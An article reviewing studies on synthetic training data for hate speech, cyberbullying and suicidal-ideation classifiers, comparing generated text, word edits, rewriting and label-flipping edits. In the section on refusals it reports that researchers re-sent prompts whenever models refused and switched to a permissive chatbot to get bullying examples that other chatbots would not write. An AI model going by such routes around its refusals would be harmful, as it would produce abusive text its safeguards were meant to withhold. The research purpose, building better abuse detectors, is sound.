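2. They had it write 50,000 hateful and 50,000 harmless posts, with prompts such as "Write a hateful social media post about religion". In half of the setups the prompt named a group, and each group got an equal share of about 7,140 posts per label.
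3. They trained a classifier, DeBERTa, on the 1,000 gold posts, ran it on the generated posts, and dropped every post where its answer differed from the label they had requested.
4. They kept up to 15,000 posts per label, added them to the gold posts and trained a new DeBERTa classifier on the whole set.

Casula and Tonelli tested sixteen setups, combining four generators (OPT, T5 and an instruction-tuned version of each), two ways of showing the examples, and prompts with or without a group name. They ran each setup five times on different samples of the corpus.

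Naming the groups in the prompts was also meant to counter identity bias. If half of the generated posts about every group are harmless, the classifier can't predict the label from the group's name. But this only works if the generator writes about the group in the prompt, and it often didn't. Two annotators read 70 filtered texts from each setup. Of the texts that made sense and whose prompts had named a group, only 36% to 66% were about that group. One request for a hateful post about age produced an insult aimed at white men.

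### What the filter lets through

The filter is needed because a generator may write something harmless when prompted for hate. Suppose 80% of the generated texts match the requested label and the filter classifies 85% of texts correctly. Out of 100 texts, it keeps 68 with the right label and 3 with the wrong one, so label accuracy rises from 80% to about 96%. This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the content of the texts. They may instead follow a pattern, because the filter was trained on the same 1,000 posts that the developer is trying to improve on.

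Imagine that "gay" appears mostly in hateful gold posts, and that the filter therefore flags 40% of harmless posts about gay people but only 5% of harmless posts about some other group. The developer requests 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts about each group. All the harmless requests succeed, but 200 of the hateful requests produce harmless text. The filter recognizes 90% of hateful text about either group. It keeps the following:

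| | Posts about gay people | Posts about the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as harmless | 600 | 950 |
| Kept as hateful, correctly | 720 | 720 |
| Kept as hateful, wrongly | 80 | 10 |
| Share labelled hateful | 57% | 43% |

The developer wanted a balanced set, but in the resulting set "gay" again predicts hate. The filter removed 400 of the harmless posts that could have corrected its bias and kept 80 mislabelled posts that reinforce it. It also removed hate it couldn't detect, such as sarcasm, so the new classifier trains mostly on kinds of hate that the old one could already detect.

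Casula and Tonelli's checks show that the filter was crude, though they didn't measure its errors by group. Where the annotators could judge the labels, they found 74% to 96% of them correct after filtering, depending on the setup. In two setups, only about 300 of the 50,000 texts requested as hateful passed the filter. In three others, 15,000 supposedly hateful texts passed, even though the annotators found only nonsense in their samples. A classifier has to give every text one label or the other, so its agreement with the requested label doesn't show that the text makes sense.

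### Word edits and plain repetition

The cheap rival was Easy Data Augmentation, which Wei and Zou (2019) introduced in *EDA*. It needs no generator, only a list of synonyms. For each new example, a program takes an existing sentence and applies one of four edits:

- Synonym replacement exchanges a few randomly chosen words for synonyms, leaving out very common words such as "the".
- Random insertion picks a word and puts one of its synonyms somewhere else in the sentence.
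- Random swap makes two words trade places.
- Random deletion removes each word with a fixed probability.

The edited sentence keeps its original label. This is usually safe, but deleting "not" from "I do not hate immigrants" reverses the meaning while the label stays "harmless". Wei and Zou point out that long sentences can undergo more of these edits than short ones and still match their labels.

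Casula and Tonelli made 30,000 edited posts, 7,500 with each operation. They also tried mixtures of 15,000 edited and 15,000 generated posts. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the gold posts alone and another on an oversampled set, which repeats the gold posts until there are 31,000. Adding synthetic posts also lengthens training, which could explain some of their benefit, and the oversampled set controls for this. At 16 posts per update, five passes over 1,000 posts update the classifier's weights about 310 times, while three passes over 31,000 posts update them about 5,800 times.

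These are the F1 scores on hateful posts, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | All posts | Gender | Race | Origin | Sexuality | Religion | Disability | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold posts only | 0.652 | 0.635 | 0.696 | 0.497 | 0.756 | 0.485 | 0.698 | 0.545 |
| Oversampling | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.740 | 0.568 | 0.787 | 0.571 | 0.732 | 0.555 |
| Word edits | 0.714 | 0.687 | 0.771 | 0.582 | 0.806 | 0.601 | 0.799 | 0.589 |
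| Best generator alone (T5) | 0.700 | 0.666 | 0.756 | 0.559 | 0.793 | 0.573 | 0.774 | 0.596 |
| Best mixture (T5 and word edits) | 0.722 | 0.695 | 0.778 | 0.596 | 0.815 | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.588 |

Word edits beat all sixteen generators overall and took almost no computing time, while generating the texts for the whole study took about 500 hours.

The best mixture improved F1 by 0.143 on religion, 0.110 on disability and 0.099 on origin. These are large gains for groups that the original classifier handled badly or had few training examples of. Word edits alone produced most of the improvement. Replacing half of the edited posts with generated ones added only 0.027 on religion, 0.009 on disability and 0.014 on origin.

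Even that small advantage is probably overstated, because 0.722 is the best of sixteen results. The sixteen mixtures average about 0.712, slightly below the 0.714 for word edits alone, and only six of them beat that score. Casula and Tonelli found the best mixture significantly better than word edits at the looser of their two statistical thresholds. A developer who had to choose a generator in advance could expect roughly no gain from adding its text to word edits.

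Age is the only group where some generators alone did better than word edits alone. The best generator scored 0.604, compared with 0.589 for word edits, and a mixture with OPT reached 0.631. Generators may help most here because word edits can only rearrange the few posts about age that the developer already has. But the scores for age varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.07, so these differences are weak evidence at most.

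The oversampling results are harder to interpret because repeating the gold posts barely changed the overall score but raised the score for every group, by as much as 0.086 on religion. Nearly every post in the corpus concerns at least one of the groups, so the overall score should probably have risen too. A version of OPT with very similar group scores has an overall score of 0.683, so the 0.653 from oversampling looks suspiciously low. If the group scores are right, repetition alone achieved 60% of the best mixture's gain on religion and about 70% of its gain on origin.

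Oversampling may also be an unfair comparison for word edits. The edited set apparently contained 15,000 hateful posts, or half the total, while repeating the gold posts would keep the hateful share at about a quarter. Some of the advantage of word edits could therefore come from the larger share of hateful posts. Increasing that share can't correct a skew between groups. If the program makes the same number of copies of every hateful post, the number of hateful posts about each group grows by the same factor, and a group name that appeared mostly in hateful posts will still appear mostly in hateful posts.

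### Realistic text did not train better classifiers

The annotators' ratings don show that more realistic text makes better training data. Across all sixteen setups, the correlation between realism and F1 is only about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. The annotators judged 86% of the texts from one Flan-T5 setup realistic, but its classifier had the second-worst F1, 0.662. The best T5 setup's classifier scored 0.700, though they judged none of its texts realistic. Nonsense didn't always help either, since one OPT setup that produced nothing else scored 0.652, the same as no augmentation.

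Casula and Tonelli do not establish why realism mattered so little. They suggest that word edits work by making a classifier robust to small disturbances, and that generated text may add vocabulary. Nonsense that has passed the filter could have both effects to some degree. It contains words that the filter associates with hate or harmlessness, in unfamiliar combinations. Training on it would mostly reinforce the associations the filter has already learned, while making the new classifier less dependent on exact phrasing. If so, much of the benefit in this experiment depended little on what the generators wrote.

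### HateCheck and the missing false alarms

Casula and Tonelli also tested the mixtures on HateCheck, whose short template sentences name seven target groups. Training on the gold posts alone gave F1 scores between 0.101 and 0.252. Adding word edits raised them to between 0.400 and 0.643. The best mixture, which used fine-tuned OPT with group names, scored between 0.458 and 0.671 and beat word edits for every group.

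That mixture was the worst of the sixteen on ordinary posts, with an F1 of 0.698. The T5 mixture that performed best on ordinary posts did worse than word edits alone for all seven HateCheck groups. The ranking depends so heavily on the test that neither result is a good basis for choosing a generator.

The researchers treat more even scores across groups as a sign of fairness, but these scores are very weak evidence of whether a classifier flags harmless sentences because they name a group. More than two-thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so a program that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of about 0.8, higher than any classifier in the experiment. The classifier trained on gold posts scored low because it missed nearly all of the hateful sentences. The improvements therefore reflect better recall, and the paper gives no false positive rates for harmless sentences such as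 "I love immigrants".

Casula and Tonelli acknowledge that generated data can make a classifier rely more on identity terms. In an earlier study of four English datasets, *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (2023), they concluded that the gains from generated text were unreliable and that its effects on lexical bias (dependence on particular words) were unpredictable.

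### Higher recall at the cost of precision

Other experiments report precision and recall separately, which makes the increase in false alarms easier to see. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wullach, Adler and Minkov, 2021) describes a much larger experiment, using five hate speech datasets of between 6,000 and 53,000 labelled texts. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the hateful texts and another on the harmless ones. A classifier trained on the same dataset then checked the output of the model trained on hateful texts. They kept a text only if the classifier scored it as at least 70% likely to be hateful, which eliminated about two-thirds of them.

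The researchers added 10,000, 80,000 or 240,000 synthetic texts, half of them hateful. The BERT classifier's F1 rose by an average of 8.1%, 11.3% and 10.1%, so tripling the data from 80,000 didn't help. RoBERTa kept improving and gained 13.2% with the largest set, while ALBERT gained only 3.1%. The researchers also tried adding the real labelled texts from the other four datasets instead, about 80,000 in most cases. This raised BERT's F1 by 7.0%, less than the 8.1% gain from 10,000 synthetic texts modelled on the target dataset. They attribute the gains from synthetic text mainly to its richer vocabulary, which included hateful words that the original training data lacked.

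Precision mostly held up when training and test data came from the same dataset, but not when Wullach and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. One of the five, from a SemEval competition, consists of tweets about immigrants and women, 40% of them hateful. When BERT had trained on the other four datasets, adding 240,000 synthetic texts raised its recall on these tweets from 43.7% to 93.1% and lowered its precision from 66.8% to 51.0%. F1 rose from 0.528 to 0.659, but these figures imply that the false positive rate also rose, from roughly 14% to 60%. Per 100 tweets, the original classifier wrongly flagged about 9 of the 60 harmless ones, and the new one wrongly flagged about 36.

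This was one of the more extreme results, and Wullach's team gives no scores by group. Still, it shows that synthetic data can raise F1 while making a classifier flag most of the harmless tweets in a dataset about immigrants and women. If an experiment reported only F1, readers would see this as an improvement.

In *A little goes a long way*, Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020) tested eight augmentation techniques on very small datasets. They expanded 25 examples of threats to 500 by copying them, applying word edits, generating text with GPT-2 or combining methods, and then trained four types of classifier on the results. With BERT, word edits did poorly, and GPT-2 text raised recall but lowered precision, a serious drawback for a harm this rare. Much simpler classifiers came close to BERT's performance when trained on a combination of three techniques, including GPT-2 generation.

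The poor result for word edits seems to contradict Casula and Tonelli, whose best single method was word edits, but the difference in starting material could explain it. Editing 257 hateful posts gives a classifier many variations on a fairly wide range of insults, but making 20 edited versions of each of 25 threats adds no new threats, which a generator can at least produce. This explanation would also fit the hint in the results for age. However, the two experiments used different classifiers and datasets, so it is only plausible.

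### Larger generators

In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), Casula and Tonelli repeated their experiment with a stronger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is about six times the size of their largest earlier generator. The best Llama setup reached an F1 of 0.709 on hateful posts, just short of the 0.714 from word edits. On age, another Llama setup beat word edits by 0.620 to 0.589. Word edits did much better on HateCheck, where the best Llama results ranged from 0.205 for trans people to 0.433 for Black people, compared with 0.485 and 0.643 for word edits.

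Llama wrote more convincing posts than the older models, but this didn't produce better classifiers. In the best-rated setup, annotators found 98% of the labels correct and 89% of the texts realistic. The classifier trained on those texts scored 0.668, the second-lowest among the eight Llama setups. The filter was the same kind of DeBERTa classifier, trained on the same 1,000 posts, so it may have discarded the texts that would have improved the new classifier most.

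The published table lists identical scores on all seven groups for one OPT-IML setup and one T5 setup, although their overall scores differ. One row is probably a copying error, so these group scores need checking.

*ToxiCraft* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a much larger role. It started from 50 to 200 labelled seed texts, and GPT-4 listed the themes that made them harmful. A program then randomly chose features such as tone, amount of swearing, country and year, and GPT-4 wrote new posts to match, sometimes with surrounding text for context. GPT-4 also rated the results. The best tenth went back into the seed pool with altered themes, and the cycle repeated until there were 1,000 synthetic texts.

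With 200 seeds, BERT classifiers trained this way scored close to or slightly above classifiers trained on the full human-labelled datasets. Their macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 89.0 against 86.0 on a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, and 70.3 against 74.0 on tweets about the 2020 US election. The results depended heavily on the generator. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4 on the first dataset, the score fell to 62.5 with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and to 38.7 with Llama 2 (13 billion).

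These results would be strong evidence for better generators, but some figures are hard to believe. On a third dataset, HASOC, classifiers trained from 50 seeds scored between 8 and 16. Marking every post harmless would score about 44, and marking every post harmful would score about 18. A classifier that scores below both must be wrong most of the time, so either something went badly wrong in training or the figures aren't macro-F1. The researchers also say they can't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the first dataset during its training. They don't compare their method with word edits or give scores by target group.

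The amount of labelled data probably still matters with newer models. *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cegin and colleagues as finding that text from language models helps mainly when labelled data is scarce. Newer projects aim for much broader coverage than seven kinds of identity. *PersonaHate* (2026) covers 34 identity groups.

### Rewriting real posts

Language models can also rewrite existing posts, which gives the developer less new material but more certainty about the label. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) used rewriting to replace datasets rather than enlarge them. Their main aim was to protect privacy, because anyone with a search engine can often trace a post in a public dataset to its author.

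They had Llama 2 paraphrase each post or make it more informal, producing at least nine versions with each type of prompt. They removed near-copies, filtered the rest with a classifier trained on the originals, and kept one randomly chosen version of each post. Classifiers trained on the rewritten posts did about as well as those trained on the originals. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, F1 on abusive posts was 0.694 with paraphrases and 0.697 with informal versions, against 0.688 with real posts. On a second dataset, of tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, F1 was 0.706 with paraphrases and 0.713 with informal versions, against 0.720 with real posts.

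The rewritten sets achieved this with fewer examples, since some posts had no version that passed the filters. Of the 2,161 tweets in the second training set, 1,444 had a usable paraphrase. Between 95% and 98% of the rejected texts failed because the classifier disagreed with the original label. Some rewrites had presumably lost their abusive meaning, but others may have been good paraphrases that the classifier misread. The filter can't distinguish between the two, and a developer would want to keep the good paraphrases.

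Paraphrasing seems to have made the classifiers less dependent on particular words. When Casula and colleagues trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and tested on the tweets, it raised F1 on abusive posts from 0.260 to 0.423. The words most typical of abuse were mainly obscenities in the original tweets, but in the paraphrases they included "person", "individual" and "expressing". These look more like words Llama 2 tends to use than signs of abuse, so the classifier may have replaced one set of shortcuts with another. On HateCheck, paraphrasing improved F1 from 0.206 to 0.236 for the classifier trained on the corpus but reduced it from 0.573 to 0.552 for the one trained on tweets. These F1 scores don't show how often either classifier flagged harmless sentences about a group.

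For languages with little labelled data, word edits can also add knowledge that a language model may lack. In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 hateful English posts, replaced the American targets and slurs with placeholders, and machine-translated the result. They then filled the placeholders with targets and slurs used in Hindi or Vietnamese, drawn from lists that native speakers had compiled. Classifiers trained on synthetic data did about as well as those trained only on the available posts in the target language, and sometimes better. The gain from substitution depended on how carefully people had chosen the replacements.

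## Synthetic text for detecting cyberbullying and suicidal thoughts

Rewriting a real post can hide who wrote it, but the developer needs the post first. Posts are especially hard to obtain for bullying among children and for suicidal thoughts, where the texts are private as well as rare. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, list the obstacles for bullying. Much of it happens in closed groups, and the ages people give on public social media are unreliable. Researchers need consent from parents, who may lack the time or interest. Annotators then have to read the abuse, which can distress them. Posts about suicide raise similar problems, because they can expose a person's health and identity during a crisis.

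OpenAI generated its first self-harm examples because it couldn't find public ones. Developers may have no right to use children's messages even when they know where to find them. Kazemi's team at Dublin City University was working with a company that wants to put a bullying filter on children's phones. The filter has to be small enough to run on the phone, so the team trained BERT, a classifier with 110 million parameters, and used large language models to write or label its training data.

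### Children's messages, machine labels and generated chats

The data that Kazemi and colleagues call authentic came from a role-play. Sprugnoli and colleagues (2018) had pre-teens act out bullying incidents in WhatsApp groups of about ten, with a victim, two bullies and supporters on each side. Each chat started from one of four scenarios, such as a shy boy inviting his classmates to his ballet show. The English version has 10 conversations and 2,192 messages, and experts marked 664 of the messages (30.3%) as harmful.

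The team set aside 439 messages for testing. The other 1,753 served for training and for deciding when to stop training. In one set of experiments, the team discarded the human labels on these messages and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) or Grok-2 label them again. In another, it discarded the messages too. Each model wrote whole conversations from the same four scenarios, and the team sampled between 1,753 and 3,506 of the generated messages. Every condition used the same human-labelled test messages, and the team trained at least 45 classifiers for each one. These are the average scores:

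| Text written by | Labels from | Messages | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Experts | 1,753 | 81.5% | 77.0 |
| Children | Experts | about 877 | 79.4% | 74.5 |
| Children | Experts | about 351 | 73.7% | 67.7 |
| Children | Llama | up to 1,753 | 79.1% | 73.5 |
| Children | GPT-4o | 1,753 | 77.9% | 70.2 |
| Children | Grok | 1,753 | 75.2% | 72.1 |
| Llama | Language model | 1,753 | 73.4% | 63.3 |
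| Llama | Language model | 3,506 | 75.8% | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 3,506 | 70.4% | 45.2 |
| Grok | Language model | 3,506 | 54.2% | 53.7 |

A program that calls every message harmless would be right 69.7% of the time. Training a classifier on the children's real messages raises accuracy to 81.5%, a gain of 11.8 points. Training on Llama's messages gives the best synthetic result, 75.8%, a gain of 6.1 points. Kazemi and colleagues describe the two results as close, but the gain from Llama's messages is only about half as large. GPT-4o's messages add almost nothing. The classifier trained on Grok's messages is less accurate than the program that flags nothing, which means that its wrong flags outnumber its right ones.

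About 350 of the children's messages trained a classifier as well as 1,753 messages generated by Llama. A classifier trained on half of the children's messages outperformed one trained on twice the full number of Llama's. If a team can get consent from even a few families, those families' conversations may be more useful than a large generated set.

Machine labels on real text did better, keeping about 80% of the improvement over the program that flags nothing. They spare annotators but don't protect privacy, since somebody still has to collect the children's messages. Generated text reduces both problems but lowers accuracy more. GPT-4o's labels agreed best with the experts (83.1% of test messages, compared with 80.4% for Llama), but the classifier trained on Llama's labels performed better. The team doesn't explain why, though perhaps the kind of mistakes in the labels mattered more than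 the number of mistakes.

A developer with no real messages might not notice the loss. Classifiers often scored above 90% on held-out synthetic messages, while accuracy on held-out real ones usually stayed below 83%. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign that the synthetic messages are less varied. Only a real test set revealed the gap, so developers who train on synthetic messages still need to collect and label some private text.

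### Mixing generated and real text

Earlier work on suicidal thoughts had given more encouraging results. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024), in *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection Using Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Llama to write the posts. A model told only to write a suicidal post may return similar expressions of despair each time. To cover more situations, the researchers built zero-shot and few-shot prompts around social factors that the psychology literature links to suicidal thoughts. A prompt might ask for a post by someone who has lost a job or whose marriage has ended.

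Factors like these can become shortcuts in the same way as identity terms. If every generated post about losing a job expresses suicidal thoughts, the classifier can learn to flag posts about unemployment. The developer therefore also needs posts that describe the same troubles without suicidal thoughts.

The researchers tested their classifiers on real Reddit posts from a University of Maryland dataset. BERT-family classifiers trained on real posts from the same dataset had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.87, while those trained only on synthetic posts scored 0.82. Adding 30% of the real training posts to the synthetic ones raised F1 to 0.88. That is only 0.01 above the best score from the full set of real posts, so the main benefit was needing fewer real posts, which is valuable because they come from people in distress.

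Mixing real and synthetic text helped much less with detecting bullying. In *SynBullying*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025) published 40 conversations generated by each of the same three models, with between 3,300 and 4,770 messages per model. They trained BERT on these conversations, on the ten that children had role-played, and on both. To test on real text, they held out one of the children's conversations at a time.

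| Training data | F1 on harmful messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Children's messages | 68.2 | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 53.7% |
| Grok | 50.5 | 57.7% |
| Llama | 53.4 | 71.9% |
| Children's and GPT-4o | 65.8 | 78.1% |
| Children's and Grok | 67.7 | 80.6% |
| Children's and Llama | 68.7 | 81.2% |

The best mixture raised F1 by half a point, which could easily be noise, and GPT-4o's text lowered the score. But these mixtures contained all the available real conversations, while Ghanadian's team used less than a third of the real posts. Generated bullying might help more when added to two or three real chats than to nine. Another difference is that a Reddit post has room to describe a person's state of mind, while the children's messages average about eight words and often depend on earlier messages.

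That dependence on context probably explains an odd change in the results for GPT-4o's text. A classifier trained on it flagged hardly anything in the first experiment, but in the second, the F1 and accuracy figures imply that it flagged roughly 55% of harmless messages. Its F1 was 49.0, while flagging every message would have scored about 46.5. For the first experiment, the team designed prompts that label each message in isolation. For SynBullying, GPT-4o labelled each message after processing the whole conversation. A polite sentence can be cruel in context, and GPT-4o marked 34.5% of its own messages as harmful, although a standard toxicity classifier flagged only 2% of them. BERT received one message at a time, so it had to learn to label polite sentences as harmful without the context that made them so.

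By the same arithmetic, the classifier trained on Llama's chats caught about 53% of harmful messages and flagged 20% of harmless ones. The classifier trained on the children's chats caught 68% and flagged 14%. If one message in a hundred on a child's phone were harmful, about 3% of the messages flagged by the first classifier would be harmful, and about 5% of those flagged by the second. Both might do better in practice, because ordinary chat is probably easier to recognize as harmless than a staged quarrel. Still, neither looks ready to alert parents at its current threshold.

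### Roles, bystanders and escalation

In a later study, the Dublin group looked more closely at what the generated chats get wrong. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared the SynBullying conversations with the ten role-played ones. Some broad patterns survived. Bullies issued more commands and accusations than victims in every set, and their messages were more toxic. Grok and Llama also divided the messages among the roles in nearly the same proportions as the children. Other patterns changed a great deal:

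| | Children | GPT-4o | Grok | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by victim's supporters | 28.7% | 43.4% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Supporters' messages that defend or apologize | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |
| Supporters' messages with humor | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Bullies' messages with humor | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Correlation with the children's rise and fall in toxicity | – | 0.55 | −0.33 | 0.49 |

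In the role-play, the victim's friends fought back. They issued commands and accusations in 19.8% of their messages, about twice the bullies' rate, and their messages were on average two-thirds as toxic as the bullies'. In the generated chats, the friends mostly just defend the victim. A classifier trained on these chats could learn that messages defending someone are harmless, and miss abuse sent by defenders. The Dublin experiments would count this as an error because they label a message harmful regardless of who sends it.

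Humor could mislead a classifier in a similar way. In the children's text, the bullies and their supporters often joked, and the victim's friends sometimes did too. The bullies in Grok's text rarely joke, so it has few examples of mockery without open insults. In all three generated sets, nearly every joke comes from the bullies' side, which might lead a classifier to treat joking itself as hostile.

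The generated text also contains too few messages from bystanders who encourage the bully. GPT-4o, Grok and Llama all produced a smaller share of these messages than the children did. Such messages may contain no insult, so a classifier is unlikely to learn to detect them from examples of other kinds of bullying.

Toxicity in the children's role-played chats peaked early and again near the middle, then declined. Llama came closest to both the level and the overall trend, while Grok's toxicity tended to fall where the children's rose. This difference in timing can't have affected the BERT classifiers above, which process each message separately. It would matter for a system that monitors a conversation as it unfolds to warn someone before the bullying gets worse.

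Grok and Llama wrote too many sexist insults, and Grok added racist ones, which the children's chats didn't contain. The ballet scenario, which invites sexist remarks, can't explain the excess because it accounts for only about 40% of Grok's and Llama's messages, compared with 49% of the children's. A classifier trained on the generated chats could learn to flag words for girls, women and ethnic groups unless the chats also use those words harmlessly. None of the Dublin studies reports false positive rates by group.

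Kazemi and colleagues didn't train a classifier in this study, so these effects on detection are predictions. The comparison is also based on ten conversations, and a GPT model labeled the messages as jokes, accusations or defenses. A different model might give different percentages, but it probably wouldn't close a gap between 25% and 99%.

Human readers mostly missed the distortions. Two computer scientists and a social scientist rated 20-message excerpts without knowing who had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, they scored Llama's chats 4.36 for social realism and the children's 4.38. They rated the roles in Grok's chats more plausible than those in the children's, by 4.71 to 4.51. Casula and Tonelli had found that realistic text didn't train better hate speech classifiers. One reason may be that readers judge the plausibility of each excerpt and can't see that the defenders behave alike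 across many chats.

The role-play may itself be a poor guide to real bullying. *BullyBench*, a 2025 project, criticizes existing youth datasets for relying on unrealistic, scripted role-play. Its own dataset comes from 15- and 16-year-old co-researchers. Adolescents who choose to write examples for a study can supply current slang and believable bystander roles, and no one has to read their private messages.

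### How refusals distort the data

Language models sometimes refuse to write abuse. SynBullying told the models that the chats would help detect cyberbullying, asked for profanity, and repeated the prompt whenever a model refused. Repeating a prompt restores the number of examples, but not necessarily the mix of different kinds of abuse.

Suppose a generator would write texts of type *x* with probability *p*(*x*) if it never refused, and that it completes a text of that type with probability *a*(*x*). The share of type *x* in the finished dataset is

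*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*a*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*′)*a*(*x*′),

where the sum runs over all types. If half of the threats would be vague and half specific, and the model completes 50% of the vague ones but only 5% of the specific ones, vague threats make up 91% of the dataset. A developer who keeps trying until there are 500 threats gets about 455 vague ones and 45 specific ones. More attempts produce more of both in the same proportion, because *a*(*x*) hasn't changed. The dataset is thinnest for credible threats, where a missed message could do the most damage.

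A model can also comply with the prompt but write something mild. The prompt asked for strong language, but Kazemi and colleagues counted 0.03 swear words per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-4o's chats, compared with 0.78 in the children's. The toxicity classifier flagged 19% of the children's messages and 2% of GPT-4o's. In the later study, the three readers found no bullying in 8 of 24 excerpts from GPT-4o's chats, but found it in every excerpt from the other sources.

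The count of harmful messages didn't reveal this. SynBullying reports similar rates of harmful messages for GPT-4o (34.5%) and the children (36.4%), but the children's figure matches GPT-4o's own labels for their messages, of which human experts marked 30.3% as harmful. GPT-4o therefore supplied both sides of the comparison, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record how severe a message is.

The Dublin researchers attribute GPT-4o's mildness to its safety training. That is plausible, but safety training can't explain every gap. Grok was the most abusive of the three models, with 40% of its messages flagged as toxic, yet it also wrote too little encouragement of harassment. The prompt may have led the models to write supporters who trade insults. A developer who switched to a more permissive generator would get harsher text, but that text might still lack the quieter forms of bullying.

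The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that generated abuse reflects models' "reluctance to generate certain categories of harm". Its source is *Bias and Cyberbullying Detection and Data Generation with Transformer AI Models* (Kumar, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which describes attempts in the spring of 2024 to get several chatbots to write biased and bullying text. Gemini 1.5 readily supplied 100 examples of words and phrases in biased and neutral uses. Most models were more reluctant to write bullying, and trying to get it often led to delays, broken sessions or temporary bans.

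These trials support the survey's claim only loosely. The researchers used public chatbots and changed their prompts as they learned what worked, so the trials can't give a dependable refusal rate for each kind of harm. Their example of an error message came from a request for a line from a Tina Turner song, which the chatbot blocked over copyright. The trials show that some 2024 chatbots resisted requests for bullying more than requests for bias. They don't show how models' resistance compares across threats, self-harm and sexual harassment, or how current models behave.

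Kath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Meguellati and colleagues, who had models write explanations of toxic posts as extra training text. The models often left out the offensive words, which a classifier needed as evidence. Meguellati's team had to redesign their prompts and compare the output with explanations written by people.

Kumar and colleagues got around the refusals with Pi, a chatbot from Inflection AI that readily produced examples of bullying about age and supplied a significant part of their bullying data. But if a permissive model writes most of the harmful examples and other models write most of the harmless ones, a classifier can score very well on held-out synthetic text by recognizing each model's style, and it could then fail on messages from children. Using the same generator for both classes removes that shortcut, though it may mean accepting fewer examples.

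## Label-flipping edits written by people and by language models

A classifier can't use writing style as a shortcut if each harmless example is a lightly edited copy of a harmful one. Label-flipping edits, also called counterfactually augmented data, can supply such pairs. An editor makes the fewest changes needed to turn a sexist or hateful post into a harmless one, and the classifier trains on both versions.

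In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) use the example "I do not like female engineering teachers". Deleting "female" turns it into a complaint about engineering teachers in general. Only that word differs between the two sentences, so a classifier trained on both can't use "do not like" or "teachers" to tell them apart. ChatGPT's edit, "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers", is also harmless but shares fewer words with the original.

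### Human editors and three generators

Writing such edits by hand is slow, so Sen's team tested whether programs could write them. The human edits came from two existing datasets. In one, crowdworkers had rewritten sexist posts to make them harmless. In the other, experts had edited hateful text to make it harmless and harmless text to make it hateful.

The team used three language models to generate edits for comparison with the crowdworkers' edits. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to make small changes to a sentence, such as adding a negation or replacing a word. It has no information about what the label means, so its changes may or may not flip the label. The team gave ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a much smaller open model, instructions similar to the crowdworkers'.

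All the training sets for a task were the same size, so no classifier had the advantage of more data. Edits made up half of the examples for hate speech and a quarter for sexism, and all the sexism edits turned sexist posts into harmless ones. The team trained RoBERTa classifiers five times on each set. It tested them on held-out posts from the original dataset, on HateCheck, and on posts from other sources (three datasets for sexism and four for hate speech).

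Human edits made the classifiers worse on the original dataset and better on nearly all other datasets, as one would expect if the edits had removed shortcuts that work only within one dataset. For hate speech, human edits produced the best average macro-F1 outside the original dataset, followed by ChatGPT's edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits did best. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits did poorly.

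The team ran 30 significance tests on its main comparisons, and all but one showed a statistically significant difference. But each test covered tens of thousands of posts, enough to make even a small difference significant. These results are therefore not evidence of a large advantage for human editors.

The best trained classifiers also beat Perspective on every outside dataset except one. ChatGPT often beat the classifiers when the team asked it to label the test posts. But its performance dropped sharply on a sexism dataset published after its launch, and the team suspects that its training data included some of the older test sets.

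### Edits that leave the label unchanged

The main weakness of the automatic edits was that many didn't work. Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype. The team's program labelled the new sentence non-sexist anyway, because it gave every automatic edit the opposite of the original's label.

To find out how often this happened, two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each program for each task, without looking at the originals. Overall, 57% of the automatic edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had the wrong label. ChatGPT's error rates were 14% and 42%, so the other two programs must have averaged about 79% and 84%.

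If the samples were typical, multiplying each failure rate by the share of edits in the training set gives the share of all training labels that were wrong:

| Source of edits | Sexism: failed edits | Sexism: wrong training labels | Hate speech: failed edits | Hate speech: wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14% | 3.5% | 42% | 21% |
| Polyjuice and Flan-T5 (average) | about 79% | about 20% | 84% | 42% |

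In a hate speech training set of 1,000 texts, 500 would be ChatGPT edits, and 210 of those would be mislabeled. This fits the results, in which ChatGPT's edits fell further behind human edits on hate speech than on sexism.

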